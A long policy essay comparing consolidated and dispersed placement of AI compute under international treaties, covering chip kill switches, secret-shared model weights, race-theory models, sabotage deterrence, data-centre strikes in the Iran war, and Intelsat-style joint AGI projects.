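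A lead of days may not be enough. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead of that size has not given the United States control over China, so a lead of a week would matter only if progress had become much faster by then. Chips also determine how many copies of a model a state can run. Once the other four hosts had an equivalent model, they could together run four times as many copies as the seizer to do AI research.

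A more basic problem with matching is that the other states would also be training the forbidden model. If governments mainly fear that one of them will dominate the rest, matching restores the balance. But if they agreed to the limits because the model itself is dangerous, training a second one doesn't help. Scher and colleagues take the latter view because they think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. So they think a useful response has to stop the run, which is partly why they prefer consolidated sites that other states could disable.

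### Remote shut-off

A remote shut-off would let parties outside the host state disable chips or a whole site after a seizure. Scher and colleagues would give the Executive Council the power to deactivate chips whose use inspectors could not verify. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes putting half of the project's compute in the United States and giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches. The switches are meant to protect against the United States itself, which might take over the data centres once the project had developed AGI. The IOCCR plan would let a minority of members, around 30%, switch off compute wherever it was.

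According to Ansari, the most detailed design comes from an engineer named Petrie. It uses the thousands of small security blocks that could also count a chip's operations, and gives each block control of circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the block makes its part of the chip fail. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old licence.

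With this design, chips stop working unless somebody renews their licences, so a host gains nothing by cutting the cables. But the licences have to be short. On a month's licence, 2 million chips could complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run five times, compared with about a sixth of the run on a day's licence.

RAND has described a milder version, in which a chip drops to 1% of its speed when its licence expires. At that speed, the 2 million chips would need 19 months for the run instead of six days. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later, so the idea has some commercial precedent.

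In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as plausible but still without working prototypes. Seizure is also the hardest case for them. For inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves a visible trace, but a state that has openly seized a data centre no longer cares about traces. It has the chips, its own engineers and as much time as its rivals allow. The switch would have to withstand attempts to disable it under those conditions, for example by permanently destroying the chip when somebody opens its case. Petrie and colleagues propose fuses that would do this, but expect that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

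### Who may press the switch

If the United States and China must both agree, the effect of a shut-off depends on whether chips run or stop by default. If shutting chips off needs a decision by MIRI's Executive Council, where each country has a veto, either could seize a site and then block the shut-off, so the switch would work only against third countries. If chips instead needed a licence that both governments had to renew, either could disable the other's chips by refusing to sign.

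As a compromise, the IOCCR plan would let 30% of members switch off a site. That threshold is low enough to make it hard for a coalition to shield a member that has seized a site, and it gives small states some power. It should also be high enough that one state, or a few, could not switch off a site alone. The number is only illustrative, and could be above 50%. At 30%, three members could switch off a site in a regime of nine, and 45 could in a regime of 150. Those 45 might use the power to extort concessions from a country whose hospitals and banks ran on the chips.

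Mistakes and stolen credentials are another risk. Suppose each of nine members had a 1% chance a year of triggering the switch wrongly. If any one of them could shut everything down, the chance of a false shutdown would be almost 9% a year. If three had to act and their errors were independent, it would be less than one in 10,000. Errors would not be fully independent, since one hacker might break into several governments, but requiring several holders to act still removes most of the risk.

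States may refuse to accept remote disablement. Ansari thinks the main objection to it is political, because whoever controls it gains leverage that many governments would find unacceptable. Designs that spread this authority among several countries exist only in outline. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might well reject kill switches. It mentions an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own.

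Under Finnveden's version, no member could shut down another's chips, which limits abuse but also makes it less effective against a seizure. Suppose the United States seized 5 million chips on its territory, half of them owned by other members. By destroying their half, those members would lengthen the breakout time for 10²⁷ FLOP from 2.3 days to 4.6. They would still have the 5 million chips outside the United States, twice as many as the United States had left.

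### Encrypted and divided weights

A shut-off is meant to stop a host from computing. Forethought also wants to stop the host from using a model that the project has already trained. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could open them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought lists nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Six would have to agree, so the five English-speaking countries would need at least one other founder to open the weights, and any four founders could prevent that.

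Forethought suggests a standard technique called Shamir's Secret Sharing. To divide a secret number so that any two people can recover it, someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point is consistent with every possible secret. Requiring six people takes a fifth-degree curve, which only six or more points can determine. Members would divide a short decryption key this way, rather than the terabytes of weights.

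The division protects a stored model, but not necessarily one in use. Chips need decrypted weights to run a model, so a host that seized a working site might copy the weights from the chips' memory. A link of 100 gigabits per second could transfer a trillion-weight model, which takes up two terabytes, in under three minutes. Some chips, including the H100, can hide their memory from the machine's owner. In April 2026 Ansari reported that this protection did not yet work across several chips at once, as a frontier model requires, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would allow it. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on Intel processors.

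A host that obtained a decrypted model would have a much shorter breakout time. Two million chips would perform 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's limit on further training of existing models, in less than a minute. Encryption also would not stop a host from using the chips to train a new model from scratch.

Several researchers have proposed that a large new training run should start only after all the required governments have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Ansari puts this proposal in the least mature category because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a government doesn't respond.

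The two-thirds rule could also fail the United States, because six of the other eight founders could combine their parts and open the weights without it. The treaty would forbid this, since releasing weights needs two-thirds of the votes and the United States has 52% of them, but the cryptography checks only the number of founders. The rule could also let four founders keep the model locked when the rest urgently needed it, perhaps to defend against an attack.

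### Enrichment plants on foreign soil

Governments have had similar fears about uranium enrichment plants, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands founded in 1971, resembles the 1946 idea on a small scale, since each country has a plant. If one country seized its plant, its partners would still have the others. The best-known loss was a theft by A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

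A dispute with a host state can leave a foreign investor without a plant's output even if the host seizes nothing. Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, in the 1970s. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the two governments disputed the contract, and Iran received no enriched uranium from the plant. A state that owns a quota of compute on another state's territory would run the same risk.

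*Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (Thomson and Forden, 2006) proposed that a multinational consortium run Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The proposal was meant to resolve the dispute over Iran's programme and drew on a report issued the year before by experts the IAEA had convened. To guard against an Iranian takeover, the centrifuges would be able to destroy themselves. A crucial, hard-to-make bearing might be designed to break if the machine's rotor stopped, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Forden and Thomson in JIR* (2006), so a host that stopped the machines to move or copy them would ruin them. Iran kept Natanz under national control, so nobody tested the idea.

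The most developed recent case is Saudi Arabia, which wants to enrich uranium and whose crown prince has threatened to build nuclear weapons if Iran does. In 2023 the Biden administration discussed a plant on Saudi soil that Americans would build and run. Analysts called it a "black box" because Saudi staff would have no access to the technology. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* lists further precautions against a Saudi takeover. US troops could be stationed at or near the plant as a deterrent, and there was speculation about a remote shutdown mechanism or a covert way to disable the plant. Brookings advised against building the plant for the time being and favoured a moratorium of perhaps ten years.

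Negotiators also used location as a safeguard. Saudi Arabia reportedly asked for the plant to be on land under long-term lease to the United States or on a US military base, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank. A takeover would then mean a confrontation with American forces. Siting compute this way would conflict with inspection, which is hardest on military bases. The Arms Control Association's *Saudi Push for Enrichment Raises Concerns* pointed out that, even with a black box, it was unclear how Washington would respond if Riyadh tried to nationalise the plant.

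The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 postpones the decision on Saudi enrichment. Davenport (2026) reported in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that it calls for a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If the study favours it, the United States could build and operate the plant. Atlantic Council analysts also expected US companies to run any such site. But Davenport found it unclear how Washington would keep the technology from leaking or secure the plant in a conflict. Trump has made the deal conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel.

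An American crew would protect a data centre from seizure less than it would protect an enrichment plant. Few people know how to run advanced centrifuges, but many engineers around the world already operate Nvidia chips, and a seizer would need their help for only days or weeks. Stationing troops at a data centre could deter a host such as Saudi Arabia, which depends on the United States for its defence. It would not work against the United States or China, because neither would let the other station soldiers at its data centres.

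## Whether balance or consolidation does more to stop a race

A race can do damage even if nobody seizes a data centre or breaks a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how racing makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety research and leads them to keep more secrets, so the public hears less about the dangers. Officials might then accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

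Dispersal and consolidation each come with an argument that they would end the race. The argument for balance is:

1. States race because they fear that a rival will dominate them.
2. A state can dominate others through AI only if it has far more compute than they do.
3. A share cap stops any state from having far more compute.
4. So a share cap removes the fear, and with it the race.

The argument for consolidation is:

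1. States race because they have separate projects.
2. If one shared project did all frontier development, no state would have a rival.
3. So nobody would be left to race.

Requiring rivals to share one project is a much stronger demand than requiring them to keep their chips in a few buildings. Ten developers could rent halls on the same campus and still compete, and a joint project could work on four campuses. MIRI's draft leaves the chips with their private owners, so it would not reduce the number of projects. Without a merger, gathering chips can slow a race only by making each side's restraint easier to check.

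### Safety and speed in the 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

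A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the cut brings in ε*es*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

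*es*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ = 1, full enmity and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the world faces a 50% risk. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which every team knows every capability. For µ = 1 their formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities known | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities known |
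|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

The table supports consolidation, since merging five teams into two cuts the risk in every column, and a single team has no reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. However, they found that extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

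The argument for balance is that a share cap would lower enmity, *e*, if it meant that losing the race no longer led to domination. The right-hand columns show how much that could help. But a cap would also bring the rivals closer together. When capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and full enmity chooses a safety level of 0.4, and still chooses 0.4 if a cap halves both the lead and the enmity. In this model, balance makes the race safer only if enmity falls proportionally more than the lead does. If the lead vanishes, the leader takes no precautions, however mild the enmity.

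The information result is awkward for any regime with inspectors, since their job is to tell each side about the other. But the result depends on the model's assumption that each team chooses only once, so a team cannot use what it learns to respond to a rival or to keep a bargain.

### Later models

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied states racing for a dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, which supports a cap if the cap reduces the advantage of a small lead. They also revised the earlier finding about information, concluding that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. Equal shares of compute would make states more likely to discover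 they are close.

Information looks more helpful when rivals can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they hold back without any treaty. At levels in between, either pattern can last. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

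Equality between firms helps in their model too. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, whatever the leader does, but two level firms can both pause if their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety. By that reasoning, a China with a seventh of America's chips has little reason to slow down first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. However, each country in its model decides only once, and the paper leaves races among more than two players to future work. The second limit matters for dispersal, which would create more players.

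*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they compete, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same research effort for all three, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. The scenario's inputs are assumptions, so the size of the drop is illustrative. The companies never merge, so in this model a limit that binds all of them is enough to slow the race without consolidation. One company's restraint achieves much less because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

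*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) examines states that have agreed to pause, and its result goes against the balance argument. If a follower six months behind secretly resumes work while the leader stands still, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's published or leaked ideas, and that source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth its monitoring cost to both sides only if a cheating state would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, so an agreement between states with equal compute fails from the first day.

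If monitoring costs half as much, the equal rivals need only about 3.5 months of warning and can then sign an agreement. This is the strongest argument for combining balance and consolidation, because moving from 2,000 sites to 200 would cut the inspectorate by about four-fifths on the earlier estimate. However, consolidation would not reduce the cost of monitoring for undeclared sites, which a cheat would probably use.

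Compute also keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the warning time shrinks even if both sides comply. If the warning time starts at 12 months, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or after 11 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. Parties that met a share cap by adding chips elsewhere would shorten the useful life of their own treaty. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought argues that chips that pile up during a pause could fuel a much faster burst of AI progress if the pause collapsed.

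### Two states against a third

A one-third cap stops any single state from outweighing the rest, but two states at the cap together hold two-thirds of the compute. The cap has to be 25% to keep every pair at or below half, and about 17% to keep every group of three there, which requires at least six hosts.

If the United States, China and a group of American allies each ended up with a third of the chips, China would see that the American camp had twice as many as it did. That is much better for China than today's ratio of seven to one between the two countries alone, so the cap would still give it less to fear. But the cap would not remove the possibility of domination, as the balance argument claims it would.

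To handle this, the European tank treaty also limited each alliance to half of the permitted total. That worked only as long as the alliances lasted. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and three of its former members joined NATO in 1999. A compute treaty could limit alliances as well as states, but it would have to specify which states belong to which alliance, and governments that call themselves neutral would resist any classification.

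### Battleships, cruisers and algorithms

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a test of shares among rivals who were racing. It allotted tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in a ratio usually written 5:5:3:1.75:1.75.

| Navy | Capital ships allowed, in tons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 31% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 31% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18% |
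| France | 175,000 | 10% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10% |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race in the ships it covered, although no navy had as much as a third of the signatories' total capital ship tonnage. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) reports that Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships.

The ratios were only part of the reason. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and the British and Japanese governments were both desperate to save money. They also knew that the United States could outbuild them, and President Harding was ready to say so. A cap on AI compute would save governments little money, because companies pay for most of the data centres, and it might reduce tax revenue.

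Competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the navies built many cruisers at the maximum size. A 1927 conference at Geneva failed to reach agreement on cruisers, and the powers did not cap them until the London treaty of 1930. Japan also resented its ratio, which raised the coalition problem again by allowing the United States and Britain together more than three tons for each Japanese ton. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Maurer and Maurer blame the collapse mainly on American withdrawal from world affairs during the Depression, which persuaded Japanese naval leaders that the United States would not build more warships.

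Algorithms are the nearest AI equivalent of cruisers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a state with 20% of the world's chips and a year's lead in algorithms can match a state with 60%. A cap that kept chip holdings equal would push rivals to compete on algorithms, which inspectors cannot count. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by banning research into more efficient training, as the London treaty limited cruisers, but such research is much harder to detect than a ship.

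States could get around limits on chips by hiding some, scattering others in groups too small to register, or designing new ones that the measure undercounts. H100-equivalents count speed and ignore memory, so a chip with modest speed and a lot of fast memory would use up little of a state's allowance. States could also shift chips from serving customers to research without changing their share.

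### Sabotage between separate projects

The argument for consolidation assumes that states with separate projects must race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang disputed this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect each great power to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, first through covert interference with training runs and, if necessary, through physical attacks on data centres. They argue that a state gains nothing by racing if it expects its rivals to stop it before it finishes. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. To keep it stable, they propose that states build data centres far from cities, open them to some observation and agree on the steps of escalation.

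The credibility of such a threat depends on the number of sites. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If an attack on any one site has a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying every site is 81% with two sites, 12% with twenty and less than one in a billion with two hundred. Consolidation would therefore give MAIM the credibility it lacks today.

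Mazarr sees the same change as a danger. Nuclear peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, so neither gained by going first. MAIM instead relies on striking first. With few sites, a government that misread its rival's progress could act on the mistake within hours. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that such misreadings are likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argues that the tension comes from superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

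The comparison with nuclear weapons overstates the danger of a first strike. An attacker gains from striking missile silos first because that destroys the weapons that would hit back. A strike on data centres leaves the victim's missiles, drones and hackers in place, so the attacker should expect to lose its own data centres next. This holds as long as armed forces can fight without their data centres, but they will depend on them more each year.

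Unequal shares also break the symmetry between the two sides. If each side destroyed the other's data centres in the earlier example of 20 million chips, China would lose 2 million chips but erase a deficit of 12.4 million. The state that is behind has more to gain from the destruction of both sides' data centres, and a state with a secret reserve of chips has more to gain still. Equal shares and accurate registers both make a first strike less attractive, so concentrating chips at a few sites is safer in a regime with balance and inspection than it would be without them.

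Instead of consolidation, Mazarr recommends that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its data centres. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive in one leap that gives somebody control of the world, and he reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. If he is right, the fear of domination in the balance argument is less justified than its supporters think. But a state that hides its data centres cannot let inspectors count them, so his proposal would make any cap on compute unenforceable.

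The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, includes a treaty with a version of MAIM in its Plan A. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Forethought's account of the plan puts nearly all American data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips stop unless the other side keeps sending permission, and either side can destroy the other's data centres if it detects cheating. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argued in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that putting the data centres abroad lets a state destroy them without starting a world war. The plan depends on having few sites, because neither side could carry out the threat against hundreds.

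### Data centres under fire in the Iran war

In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power. Kahn (2026), also in Fortune, reported outages in banking and payments.

In July, as the attacks continued, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, grouped the data centres with the refineries and tourist sites that Iran was hitting to inflict economic damage in response to military force. As of mid-September, AWS could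 not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones, and customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026)).

Iran's strikes show that a middling military power without nuclear weapons can put large data centres out of action for months. They also fit the worry about unequal stakes, since Iran had few comparable data centres to lose in return. They do not test MAIM's central claim, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

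AWS had spread its customers' data over several buildings in each region, which protects against a fire or a power cut but did not protect against a campaign of strikes. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that some customers lost data permanently. Dispersing sites across one country or one gulf therefore does much less for a regime's safety than dispersing them across continents. Dispersal also puts host countries at risk, since Iran attacked American property on Emirati and Bahraini soil. Mongolia and Canada would accept the same risk under the plan described above.

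### Who gives up what first

Both arrangements start with one state holding most of the compute, and that state has to give something up before it can be sure of getting anything in return. The United States was in this position in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs.

That year the US Joint Chiefs of Staff advised settling the controls before sharing anything, because any disclosure would help other countries catch up. The agreed safeguards should then determine how much the United States revealed. They also wanted to act soon, because they expected American pre-eminence to fade. They did not expect inspection to be perfect, and warned that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee".

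Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would take over dangerous atomic activities in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

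Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls, and the veto would stay. The American plan required Moscow to open its territory to inspectors while Washington still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required Washington to destroy its bombs before it could check whether Moscow was building any.

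Neither side conceded much. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections but rejected international ownership of plants, and in May 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked. A better sequence probably would not have saved the talks, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Joint Chiefs had expected any great power to need at least five to seven years, even with foreign equipment.

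A compute treaty could sequence its steps more easily, because some concessions are easy to reverse. A laboratory that stops a training run can restart it the same day. Chips that have gone to another country are much harder to get back, and nobody can take back knowledge after sharing it. This suggests that the leader should first exchange information, then admit inspectors, then stop the forbidden runs, and only then change the shares of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a similar first step, in which governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and report on their internal AI capabilities. Even that carries a risk, because an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

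China would recognise this as the order of steps the United States proposed in 1946. It would open its sites to inspection while the United States kept 72% of the world's compute and promised to share later. The parties could reduce the problem by writing the later steps into the treaty with dates and by meeting the cap from new production, so that American companies kept the chips they have and gave up part of their future purchases. If the companies refused when the date came, China could expel the inspectors and resume its own runs, though from a weaker position than if it had equal compute.

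Washington has less reason to hurry than it had in 1946, when the Joint Chiefs wanted an early bargain because the American atomic lead would not last. The American lead in compute looks secure for some years because Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's, but the lead in models looks much less secure because Chinese developers are only months behind. An American president who cares mostly about chips will want to wait, while one who cares about models will see the case for a deal.

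Moving to a single shared project would be harder still. The United States would have to give foreign staff its best models and methods, which is the disclosure the Joint Chiefs wanted to withhold until controls worked. If the project broke up, every member would leave with that knowledge, and the race would resume between more evenly matched states. Inspecting separate projects avoids this, so a leading state could accept MIRI's kind of consolidation years before it could accept a merger.

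### Whether China would sign and cheat

Some American critics think any negotiation would work to China's advantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control because American courts would enforce the rules at home while the Communist Party ignored them. They say China is also behind, so slowing everybody down would help it. They add that inspectors cannot check or cap the computing time, model weights, talent and electricity that AI runs on. They would instead deny China and its partners chips, tools and cloud access, without any treaty.

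Dodge and Hochberg are right about weights and talent, but chips are easier to track, as the customs records, factory counts and satellite searches described earlier show. Their own policy depends on this, because American officials have to know where chips go to keep them from China. Dodge and Hochberg cite a fraud case in Singapore and Chinese purchases of cloud access as proof that officials often don't know. Inspectors inside China would make it easier to find out. Dodge and Hochberg's stronger argument is that export controls need no Chinese consent and do not slow American companies.

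Maurer and Maurer predicted in 2023 that China would reject nuclear arms control until its arsenal was close to America's. If China reasons the same way about compute, it will reject a freeze that leaves it with 10% and may be more interested in a cap that lets it grow.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert Chinese project would win under Plan A below 10%, because the project would have to stay hidden and still make fast progress. A commenter on the group's blog objected that China would gain anyway, because the agreement would have slowed America. That is true only if China loses less than America by stopping its declared work. A state with fewer chips and weaker models probably does lose less, so the objection has some force, and it is strongest when compute is divided most unequally.

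The deterrent may also be weaker than it looks. When Gan applies the 75% catastrophe risk to the model of a pause, the leader prefers to keep waiting for the first six months even after it catches a cheat, because resuming the race would be too dangerous. A cheat who knew this would not fear the response. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat to resume the race believable, which is a reason for the treaty to require it.

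The European tank treaty offers evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union moved weapons out of the treaty area before it signed, but inspectors could confirm the cuts that followed.

Dodge and Hochberg also leave out China's view of the problem. If inspectors could account for 99% of the work on each country's chips, the unexplained 1% would come to 20,000 H100-equivalents in China and 144,000 in the United States. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about two months on the Chinese chips and about eight days on the American ones. Until the two countries' shares of compute are closer, China has more to fear from an imperfect inspection than the United States does.

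## Designs that combine few sites with several host states

A regime could place a few large sites in several states to make national shares of compute more equal without giving inspectors more buildings to watch. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published the most concrete plan of this kind in January 2026. His project would build AGI instead of holding it back, but a stricter regime could borrow its rules on host states and voting.

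### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill takes Intelsat as his model. Governments founded the organisation in 1964 to set up and own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology.

Five of the nine founders are English-speaking countries that already share secret intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill left out China because he assumed the United States would refuse to include it, and he left out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

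The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Companies and countries that join later could buy 23%. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and have not attacked a member. MacAskill would divide half of that 10% equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the equity in return for giving up frontier training. It would also get restricted access to the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Beijing seems very unlikely to accept these terms. MacAskill lists racing or conflict with China as a possible disadvantage of his plan compared with a project led by the United Nations.

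Votes follow equity, so the United States, with 52%, could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty text leaves that condition out. Without it, the United States could take major decisions alone too if companies, whose equity carries no votes, bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting equity. The United States would then have 52 parts out of 77, or 67.5%.

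Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and the other half in other founders' territory. MacAskill favors the American half because it makes the project more attractive to Washington, and because the United States has cheaper electricity than other likely founders and could expand its supply more easily than many of them. These reasons support hosting a lot of compute in the United States, but they don't show that hosting half is safe. For safety, he relies on the kill switches and divided weights described earlier.

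### Whether half is a balance

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on location. Every data centre is on some state's territory, and that state could send soldiers to occupy it, which no government could do to a satellite.

By the earlier arithmetic, a US government that seized half of 10 million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.3 days. If the other eight founders split the remaining 5 million equally, each would have 625,000 and would need more than 18 days to finish the same run alone. To match the United States, they would have to train one model across all eight countries.

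The 50% rule also covers only the project's chips. In the earlier example of 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States had 14.4 million and all countries other than the United States and China had 3.6 million combined. American companies would keep any chips the project did not use, and a US government that had already broken the treaty could seize those too. The United States would then have at least four times as much compute as the other founders, and kill switches at the project's sites could not shut down most of it.

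The other founders may have more leverage over the United States through the supply chain. MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to withhold chips, and the machines that make them, to bring it into the project. They could repeat the threat after a seizure, but an embargo would take months to do damage and the run takes days. His safeguards would therefore slow a 50% host and make a seizure more damaging to it, but they would not offset its power.

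MacAskill might accept that. He wants a monopoly on AGI that no single country can turn into a dictatorship, and he doubts the United States would join with less influence than his proposal gives it. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea. In a footnote, Forethought reports that he now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) for ordinary commercial reasons.

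*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers pool their compute without the United States or China. Members would rely as little as possible on compute that is in non-member states or belongs to foreign companies. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 AI chips each, would give them a start. If these chips were like those at Colossus 2, the five sites together would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than that one American site. The plan would give its members some independence, but it would also add a third frontier developer to the race between the United States and China.

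*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave AGI to companies with shareholders around the world, which it presents as more practical than an international consortium modelled on Intelsat. Wide shareholding would spread the profits but do little to prevent the host government from seizing a site, because a Japanese shareholder in a Texan data centre has no control over the Texas police.

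### Small and neutral hosts

If the parties won't accept having half the compute in the United States, they could look for host states that none of them fears. A small state that seized a data centre would have fewer engineers, companies and chips of its own to combine with it. A neutral state would also have no ally to share it with.

Luxembourg already hosts sensitive government data for Estonia and Monaco, as the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* describes. But Estonia picked a trusted ally with secure, state-owned data centres, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. The United States and China have no ally in common, so each would worry about the other's influence over any small host, even a neutral one.

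Electricity also limits how much compute a small state can host. Ten million H100-equivalents would need about ten gigawatts, and a tenth of them would need more than Luxembourg's average use of roughly 0.7 gigawatts. A small state could host that tenth only by building power stations mainly for that purpose.

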